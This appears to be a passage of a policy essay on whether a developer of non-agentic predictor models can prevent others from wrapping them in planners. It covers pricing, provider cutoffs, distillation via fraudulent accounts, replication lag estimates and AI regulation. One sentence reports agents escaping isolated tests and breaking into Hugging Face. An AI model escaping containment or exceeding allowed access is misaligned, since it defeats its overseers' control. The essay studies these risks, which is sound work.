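Anthropic wasn't trying to stop planners, but the episode gives some idea of how well pricing can discourage them. Under a flat-rate plan, an extra query costs the customer nothing until a limit applies. Under per-token pricing, a search that sends 70 queries before each action costs roughly 70 times as much as an imitation loop that sends one query of the same length. A predictor-only provider could use per-token pricing to discourage extensive search without having to detect it.

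In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst at the research company describes how he responded to the email. His OpenClaw assistant organised his life, coached him on diet and exercise, and reviewed documents. At the new prices it would have cost him $25 to $50 a day, which he found unacceptable. He sent its queries to Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 instead, which cut the cost to about a twentieth, and kept his Claude subscription for serious coding.

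The higher price stopped him from using Claude for this agent, but the agent kept running on a different predictor. He judged that a lightweight personal assistant didn't need Anthropic's better models. If a task had needed them, he would have had to pay the higher price or give up the task. So a provider's refusal has most effect on planners that need something only its predictor can do, and a lead over the available substitutes helps the provider more than a well-written policy does.

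### OpenAI and Cursor

A provider that cuts off a company reselling its model may affect thousands of developers at once. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before removing nearly all its direct capacity for Claude. Windsurf restored direct access for paying users some weeks later.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Cursor's contract with OpenAI let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of control. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it had but get no new ones, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming flagship.

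OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and because of what Musk had admitted about xAI. It added that more capable models gave it a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra, but none of these reasons was an objection to coding agents.

The cutoff would also have been partial. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, or through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that resell them. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of the tool's traffic. Engadget reported that a co-founder of Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had restricted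 access and OpenAI had welcomed the affected tool.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access instead of ending it. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI set no new deadline. On 2 December, the two companies announced an agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now carries the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

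The agreement includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). By threatening to end access, OpenAI may have gained protections that it couldn't have demanded from someone who had already downloaded its weights. It's hard to tell how much it gained because, according to Clubic, neither company has explained what the protections are. Clubic also reports unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

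If revenue did play a part, a predictor-only developer should expect the same pressure. Each customer it turns away for building a planner is a paying customer, and a rival may be willing to serve them. In this case, the dispute ended with more of OpenAI's models in a tool that SpaceX had just redesigned around agents.

### Astra and verified customers

A provider can offer different customers different versions of a model, as OpenAI did with the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. Engadget reports that OpenAI had slowed Astra's development over security concerns after its agents escaped from supposedly isolated tests and broke into Hugging Face.

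On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios reported at the time, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. The announcement also describes a programme named Daybreak for gradually widening access with less restrictive safeguards.

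Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and costs the same, but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass one of its verification programmes, and to business customers through a product called Claude Security.

These restrictions apply only to certain subjects, so they don't affect most planners. A customer can build a planner around the general version of Astra to run an office or write software, and the refusals matter only when the plan requires an advanced attack. Removing dangerous text from an open-weight model's training data has a similar effect, but it gives everyone the weaker model. Verified access lets a hospital's security team use the capability without giving it to strangers. That partly answers Commey's worry that withholding a model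 may delay defenders longer than attackers.

It also makes monitoring more practical. With 500 verified customers, the same detector would flag about 29, of whom four or five would be running a forbidden planner. That share is still 15 per cent, but a small team could telephone all 29 in a week.

Verification establishes who the customer is, but not what their scaffold does. A respectable company can still have a careless employee or lose a password. The organisations that qualify for the least restricted predictor are also probably among the most likely to put a planner around it, because searching a large body of code for vulnerabilities is tedious work that people want to automate.

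## Replication: how long others need to build an equivalent predictor

If a developer published no weights, sold no access and let only its own staff query its predictor, nobody else could add a planner to it. Others might still get a predictor about as good by training their own from published methods, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a strong one, or obtaining the weights through a leak or theft. The developer's secrecy delays them only as long as the quickest of these takes.

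### Training from published methods

A rival that starts from scratch needs computing power, data and a method. Published research supplies much of the method, and a developer that builds only predictors has a special reason to publish more of it, because outsiders can't check its claim that a predictor has no hidden goals unless they know how the predictor works. Bengio and colleagues have already described how they intend to train Scientist AI. Even if a developer publishes only its results, rivals learn that such a predictor can be built, which makes it easier to justify the expense of trying.

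The time needed has varied a lot. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before Llama-3-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, matched OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open model of that kind. OpenAI had hidden o1-preview's full reasoning from customers, but this evidently didn't delay DeepSeek for long.

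### Leaks and theft

If a predictor's weights leak, others need only the time it takes to download them. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files publicly, and Meta couldn't undo the leak with takedown requests.

A developer that doesn't share its weights has fewer copies to protect than Meta had, but it must protect them for as long as its lead lasts. If the chance of a leak were 10 per cent a year, the chance of a leak within 2.6 years would be 24 per cent. The predictors that are hardest to replicate are probably also the most tempting to steal, because thieves can't get a comparable model elsewhere. But a thief gets only one version, without later improvements or the people who know how to make them.

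### Distillation and the dispute over it

If a developer does not let outsiders query its predictor, they cannot distil it. They can still distil another developer's model, and two American companies said in 2026 that Chinese rivals were doing this on a large scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it claims the companies went through resellers. One reseller network allegedly ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected nearly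 half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

If these figures are right, the average account had about 700 exchanges with Claude in total. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per customer would severely restrict a full three-step search, but it wouldn't have affected the average account. The cost was probably modest too. At an assumed ten cents an exchange, MiniMax's share would have cost $1.3 million.

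OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee (Seetharaman and Arámburo, Reuters, 12 February 2026). It claimed to have detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

In September, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, a Russian-language article that draws on Bloomberg. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fake accounts, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's own, and later trained Kimi on them.

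None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published its report. China's commerce ministry, answering similar claims from American agencies, said those claims had no factual or legal basis. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because it consists of account records that Anthropic holds. Anthropic also cites the campaigns as a reason to keep export controls on advanced chips, so it has an interest in how people interpret the campaigns.

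The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish distillation. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests K3's training data included text from Claude, but Moonshot could have picked up some of it from the public web. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers thought the accusation lacked evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

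The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for the accusation in a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes. K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32.2 per cent on one for developing software exploits. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on it, after the institutes switched off their filters. Anthropic's filters normally block advanced questions about attacks, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would learn little about them. Moonshot may also have put less work into exploits. But if The Decoder is right, a provider that refuses dangerous queries also limits what a copier can learn.

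A developer would be unwise to rely on copies being worse than its original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes a White House claim that distilled models don't reach the full performance of the original. He thinks the claim was true until recently, but gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, as a counterexample.

A predictor that returned only probabilities would give a copier much less training material than a chat model does. If a chat model's answers average 1,000 words, 16 million exchanges yield 16 billion words of text, while 16 million queries to the predictor would yield 16 million numbers.

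### How far behind the followers are

The research organisation Epoch AI compares open-weight models with the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

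That figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the benchmark data. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

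A model can have a short lag and still be much less capable than the best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used another index and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how far open-weight models trail the most capable models at computer attacks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. In most of 2025, open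 models had trailed by six to ten months.

UK AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities. The results also don't show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, so the gap may have stopped narrowing, though the two organisations measure it differently.

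A developer that keeps its predictor secret might get more time than these figures suggest, because the followers in them could query the leading models and perhaps distil them. It might instead get less, because its closest rivals are usually other closed companies. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model scoring between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index. Someone who only wants a component for an agent can buy access to any of these three models.

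### A model of delay

Suppose that a predictor costs C to replicate today, that a rival can spend B, and that better methods divide the cost by g every year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. The rival can afford it once this has fallen to B, which gives a wait of

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g).

If replication costs $1 billion and the rival has $10 million, C/B is 100. The rival then waits 4.2 years if g = 3 and 1.1 years if g = 60. The table gives the wait in years for other cases.

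| Cost divided by budget | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Raising the cost of an equivalent predictor from ten times a rival's budget to a thousand times only triples the rival's wait, so expense alone protects a developer less than it might hope.

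The values of g come from estimates of how fast the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) discusses several of these estimates. It takes the figure of 3 from Ho and colleagues (2024), whose data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

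MIRI's own analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computing than any before them. The computing needed falls by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by about 60 in a weighted average across levels. Epoch AI thinks it falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, which is consistent with the 6 in the table. Epoch AI also warns that other statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that are all around 3 or 4, but they don't all measure the same thing.

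MIRI expects the cost of building an equivalent predictor to fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the factor is between 2 and 200. At those rates, a rival that can spend a hundredth of the original cost would wait between ten months and 6.6 years. The formula is therefore better for comparing cases than for predicting a date.

The estimates of g cover only computing, but a rival must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. A rival without the right people may wait much longer than the times in the table. The formula gives no wait for a rival that can already afford the full cost, but that rival would still need months to prepare and train the model. Epoch suspects that most of the progress comes from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. If so, a developer might gain more time by keeping its data secret than by hiding its algorithms.

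Other omissions shorten the wait. Budgets grow, and chips get cheaper. If methods improve threefold each year and the rival's budget doubles, the rival waits only as long as it would at g = 6. Distillation can reduce the cost at once: with C/B at 100 and g at 6, a tenfold saving would cut the wait from 2.6 years to 1.3. (MIRI's higher rates probably include some distillation already, so it would be wrong to subtract the saving again there.)

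One pair of models suggests that even the shorter waits in the table may be too long. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computing in training as GPT-5 and scored almost as high, 148.2 against 150.0, less than six months later. The formula would need a g of about 170 to produce so short a wait. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, GPT-5 may have used more computing than it needed, and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have had help from Claude's answers. One pair can't establish a rate, but a developer would be rash to count on four years.

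### What one developer's restraint changes

Someone who wants an agent rarely needs one particular predictor, so withholding a predictor prevents only what people couldn't do without it. If comparable models and finished agents are already on sale or free to download, leaving the planner off one more predictor changes very little. A developer's restraint matters most when its predictor is well ahead of the rest, and for about as long as that lead lasts.

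Suppose three developers reach some dangerous capability in January, May and September, and each would normally start selling an agent with that capability immediately. If the January developer withholds its predictor, the first such agent appears in May instead of January. If the September developer withholds its predictor, customers have already had two agents to choose from since May. A predictor-only developer that starts behind the largest companies is more likely to be the September developer.

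This counterfactual argument is sound for a single developer but a poor excuse when every developer uses it. If ten companies have similar models, each can truthfully claim that its own restraint would change little, even though restraint by all ten would change a great deal. A developer therefore has reason to expect little from acting alone and to seek agreements with others.

A "comparable" predictor also has to be comparable at the task the planner is for. In the tests that The Decoder describes, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while the leading American models did so in 20. Likewise, a predictor that is mediocre at programming but far ahead at forecasting how a chemical will behave could give a planner a capability it can't get from other predictors.

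Supporters of withholding can reply that even a few months' delay is worth having. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A four-month delay could protect a hospital that needs three months to repair its software, but two months might achieve little.

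The reply is weaker if the developer also shuts out defenders. Giving access to verified defenders would avoid this, but the developer would give up some secrecy. Delays by different developers also don't necessarily add up. If five developers with equally good predictors hold back for the same four months, the total delay is four months rather than twenty.

### Whether rivals would copy Scientist AI

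All these lags are for ordinary language models, which many companies are competing to build. They may be a poor guide to how soon others would replicate an unusual design like Scientist AI, because rivals might not bother. Anyone who wants an agent can already build one from an ordinary language model. Anthropic says the campaigns against Claude targeted its reasoning, tool use and coding. Companies that want those skills would have little interest in a design that leaves out the ability to act.

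Accurate probabilities could change rivals' minds, since a planner's search depends on such probabilities. A rival might then copy the way Scientist AI learns to estimate probabilities but drop the restrictions meant to keep it from acquiring goals. That could be quicker than replicating the whole system, because the rival wouldn't need to reproduce the safety guarantee.

Rivals could also use the predictor without copying it. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. A system that accurately estimates whether an answer is correct or an action will succeed would be very good at such grading. If its developer sold access, a competitor could send it an agent's attempts, collect the probabilities and train the agent to score higher.

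## Norms and laws that bind other developers and users

A developer that can't stop others on its own can ask for rules that cover everyone. Such rules can reduce the number of parties able to act, make each less likely to act, or reveal attempts sooner. In the earlier example with invented figures, five developers each had a 10 per cent chance of releasing a predictor, and after a release ten people on average would try to use it for serious harm. The chance of at least one attempt was about 41 per cent, roughly the same as the chance of at least one release, because an attempt was nearly certain after any release.

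If a law halves each developer's chance of releasing, the chance of an attempt falls to 23 per cent. If instead the police and potential victims stop nine attempts in ten, one still succeeds on average after a release, and the chance of a successful attack is 26 per cent. Penalties that deter half the attackers achieve almost nothing alone, because five attackers would remain. Combining the law with these defences lowers the chance of a successful attack to 14 per cent, and adding the penalties lowers it to 9 per cent.

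### What a norm against planners would need

A norm works through what people in a field expect of one another, without needing a court. A norm against adding planners to strong predictors would work only if developers agreed on what it meant, could see whether others complied, and penalized those who didn't.

The definition could be looser than the wording of a licence, because other developers would decide the hard cases. But a loose definition lets each company judge its own products leniently, for instance by calling a trading agent a forecasting service even though it places orders.

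Compliance is easy to check when a company sells its planner. If a company runs a planner only on its own machines, perhaps to speed up its research, outsiders won't know unless an employee or an auditor reports it. Because some breaches will go undetected, the loss from being caught must be much larger than the gain from cheating. If a secret planner would earn a company $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, the company must stand to lose more than $50 million on discovery. A company with large customers could lose that much. Someone who downloads a model under a false name has no reputation to lose, so the norm would mainly influence developers.

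A norm against adding planners to predictors would be awkward to establish, since Anthropic and OpenAI already sell coding agents. A more realistic norm might allow planners but require a guardrail and outside testing for systems above an agreed level of capability.

Even that could be hard to sustain. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards its models need, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported at the time. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

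There is a reasonable argument for this condition. If one of several equal competitors pauses, the others soon reach the same capability, and they may be less careful with it. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were nearly level on Epoch AI's index that month. If every developer pauses only when it is clearly ahead, nobody pauses while the race is close. A pledge to pause if named rivals also pause would avoid this, provided the developers could check on one another.

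President Trump and six rival companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A joint promise disadvantages each company less than a solitary one because its competitors accept the same burden, and outside auditors could provide some of the visibility that a norm needs. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no Chinese developer signed it. It also concerns how the signatories run their own companies, so it would do little to stop an outsider from adding a planner to a downloaded model.

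### Permission before building

A legislature can go further and forbid building certain systems without permission. Bengio suggested in 2023 that governments ban powerful autonomous systems unless they are proven safe. The builder would bear the burden of proof, so regulators wouldn't have to show that a system was dangerous.

Bengio suggested that a guardrail with a tiny threshold for major harm could serve as proof of safety. A planner might then be legal only with a good guardrail. He didn't think ordinary testing would be enough, because testers can try only a finite number of questions and learn nothing certain about the rest. He cited agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as precedents for international rules, though he expected digital technology to bring new difficulties.

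Bengio's short proposal left "powerful" and "autonomous" undefined. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a more detailed scheme in *Keep the Future Human*. He opposes building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until people can guarantee that such systems are secure. Under his scheme, the requirements for a system depend on how many of these properties it has to a high degree.

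| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | An authority's approval | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Any system above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

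A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set limit. The caps of 10²⁷ operations in training and 10²⁰ operations per second in use would stay until countries agreed to lift them.

Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent and general. If an outsider could easily turn it into a competent agent, it would combine intelligence, generality and strong autonomy, and its developer would need approval before training it, even though the developer had left out the planner.

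His liability rules raise the same issue. Anyone who created or hosted a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it did, even if they had been careful. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system was "passive", but only if the system would stay passive after modest modification.

This test is demanding, but it's the right one for a predictor that anybody can download. Aguirre's examples make it milder than the wording suggests. He lists GPT-4 as not strongly autonomous, although Auto-GPT had put it in a loop in 2023, so presumably a model counts as strongly autonomous only if the wrapped system also performs well. Newer models that solve most of a set of real software problems inside a scaffold would be less likely to qualify as passive.

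### Who is responsible for a modified model in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act doesn't define the term, but that its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover agents. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, took the same view, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

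The Act treats a model separately from the systems that people build with it. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, the company that first supplies a model in the EU is the *model's* provider. Another company that builds the model into an agent and sells the agent may be the provider of the *system*, which carries different duties. So writing a scaffold doesn't normally make anyone responsible for the model inside it. The main exception is when a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU. A company that then brings the model into the EU inside an agent becomes the provider of both the model and the system.

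Fine-tuning can also shift responsibility to whoever modifies the model. The Commission considers them the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computing, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original counts as a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

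An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so DeepSWE's six days of training on 64 of them took no more than about 3.3 × 10²² operations. That maximum almost exactly equals the threshold of a third of 10²³, but real training runs fall well short of a processor's top speed. Together AI could also have estimated the computing used to train Qwen from public information, and a third of that would have been a much higher threshold. Training DeepSWE therefore almost certainly didn't make Together AI the provider of a new model.

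Cursor's Composer 2, by contrast, seems to meet the Commission's test for modifications. If only a quarter of the total computing went into Kimi, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, Cursor used three times as much computing as Kimi's original training, or nine times the threshold. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might currently meet the test, but that more would over time.

A scaffold involves no training, so it can never pass the threshold, however much it adds to what a model can do. WebDreamer's search, for example, left GPT-4o unchanged. The threshold is only indicative, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding, but it also says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

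Developers who become providers by modifying a model mostly have to document their changes and the new training data. Their duties are much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model, because they must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks.

The original developer also has duties that concern planners. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation. Providers of systemic-risk models must consider how others might use them in agents, so a developer of such a predictor couldn't ignore the possibility that others would add a planner just because it hadn't built one itself.

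Other parts of the Act make it easier to add planners. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies building on them documentation on how to integrate the model, including the infrastructure and tools required. Open-weight developers can avoid some of these duties, but only if they publish similar information and use a sufficiently free licence. The licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the restriction is proportionate and objective. A broad "no planner" clause would probably fail that condition, since it would also forbid harmless planners such as the one controlling the gardener's sprinkler.

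A developer whose predictor returned only numbers might argue that these rules don't apply to it, because the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model requires the ability to generate language, images or video. But that test isn't absolute, and it would be odd to exclude a predictor that could answer questions on almost any subject.

### EU rules for the agent itself

On 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules began to apply to agents that deal with people. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will deal with people, it must build in disclosure for every situation where the agent might.

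These duties apply to some people who only adapt a system. In its guidelines on transparency, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a company that modifies another company's system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name. The company that made the changes becomes the provider of the modified system. People who use a system for purely personal purposes have no duties as users. The rules also exempt free and open-source components that aren't AI systems in themselves, which probably covers a scaffold published without a model.

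Stricter rules for "high-risk" systems will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from August 2028 to safety components in certain products. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system that only points a human decision-maker to relevant data may not count as high-risk, but one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation may. A predictor that scores job applicants could therefore be high-risk even if a manager makes every decision, while an agent that waters tomatoes would not be.

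The EU classifies AI systems mainly by what is at stake for people, and much less by whether they include a planner. That protects the job applicant, but it doesn't help a developer that wants fewer agents overall. It can also burden the systems such a developer favours. The draft guidance treats supervising another system as a safety function, so a guardrail supervising a surgical robot might count as a high-risk safety component.

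The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on the same day in August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most people who write scaffolds don't provide the model, so these powers don't apply to them.

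### Size thresholds in Illinois and New York

Illinois followed California and New York in 2026 with a law on the largest models, Senate Bill 315. The bill's text on the Illinois General Assembly's website, published before final passage, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these thresholds materially identical to those in California's law and New York's RAISE Act.

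Laws that apply only above a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations leave out nearly everyone who wraps a model. A person who writes a scaffold does not train a model. The DeepSWE training run used at most about one three-thousandth of the threshold, and the same 64 processors would need some fifty years at full speed to reach it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

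It's less clear what happens when an outsider fine-tunes a model that is already above the threshold. Under an earlier draft, the original developer would not have counted as the frontier developer of a version that an unaffiliated person had modified. The modifier would have counted if they met the definition for that version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted both provisions. A court could now add the computing used in the original training to the outsider's own, in which case brief fine-tuning might make someone a frontier developer, or it could count only what the outsider used. In either case, few such outsiders would have enough revenue to face the heavier duties.

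The law does make large developers consider what their predictors might do inside a stranger's agent. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which includes cyberattacks that no human supervises and help with biological or nuclear weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. A scaffold is other software, and if its planner picked targets by the predictor's scores, the predictor clearly contributed. If the agent used the predictor only to tidy up the wording of emails, it probably didn't.

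From January 2028, large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which California and New York don't. These duties could improve the decisions of the few companies able to release a leading predictor, and those decisions matter most in the many-parties model. But they are much weaker than a requirement to get permission, which Aguirre proposes.

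A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 1.3 years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model that falls well outside the Illinois definition. EU law is more flexible, since the Commission can change the threshold and designate a smaller model.

### Control over chips, accounts and websites

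Governments could also regulate the hardware that agents run on. Aguirre would start with specialised AI chips, because only a few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy software. Each chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages. A supervising body could then permit a limited amount of computing, after which the chip would stop. The body could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

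Under his proposal, the strictest checks apply to connected groups of chips that can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about a thousand H100s. These checks would cover anyone training a leading predictor, but not someone running the published DeepSWE code on a server with eight processors, let alone someone running a laptop scaffold that queries a model over the network. Chip controls can therefore reduce how many parties can make and release a strong predictor, but once somebody has released one, they do little to stop others adding planners to it.

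Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents a large number of processors and close an account after a complaint. They would find it much harder to tell from the load on a processor whether a model was answering a doctor or running a planner.

Websites and banks see what an agent does. When an agent identifies itself under the EU's disclosure rule, a site can turn it away, slow it down or ask the person behind it to confirm an order. A dishonest agent wouldn't identify itself, so a site could admit only visitors with a credential tied to a real person or company. Its human visitors would then lose their anonymity too.

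Checks on actions avoid the problem of identifying agents. A bank can require a second confirmation for every large transfer, and a laboratory that makes DNA to order can screen every order, whoever or whatever placed it. These checks work even against an agent built on stolen weights, but every supplier has to do them well. If each of twenty laboratories has a 95 per cent chance of catching a dangerous order and an attacker tries them all, the chance that at least one lets the order through is 64 per cent. The first laboratory to catch the order could warn the others, so a shared reporting system may help more than a small improvement in screening.

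### Arguments against binding everyone

Rules that covered every planner would mostly burden harmless people. If 100,000 people applied for a licence to run a scaffold, spending one hour on each application would occupy about 56 officials for a year, and an hour is hardly enough to review an unfamiliar program. A hypothetical $50,000 safety case would cost 36 times as much as the SERA training run that reached 44 per cent on its benchmark. Students and small companies would give up first, and criminals wouldn't apply. Licensing a handful of strong predictors makes far more sense than licensing every program around them.

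Licensing predictors has a different drawback. It gives the licensed companies the power to decide who may use the best systems and on what terms, and a government could pressure them. Aguirre accepts that this is a real danger, but he doubts that open weights would solve it, since a few companies still dominate operating systems despite the free alternatives. He would prefer public or nonprofit developers and wider ownership of AI companies. Few such institutions exist, so a strict licensing law passed soon would mostly entrench the current leaders.

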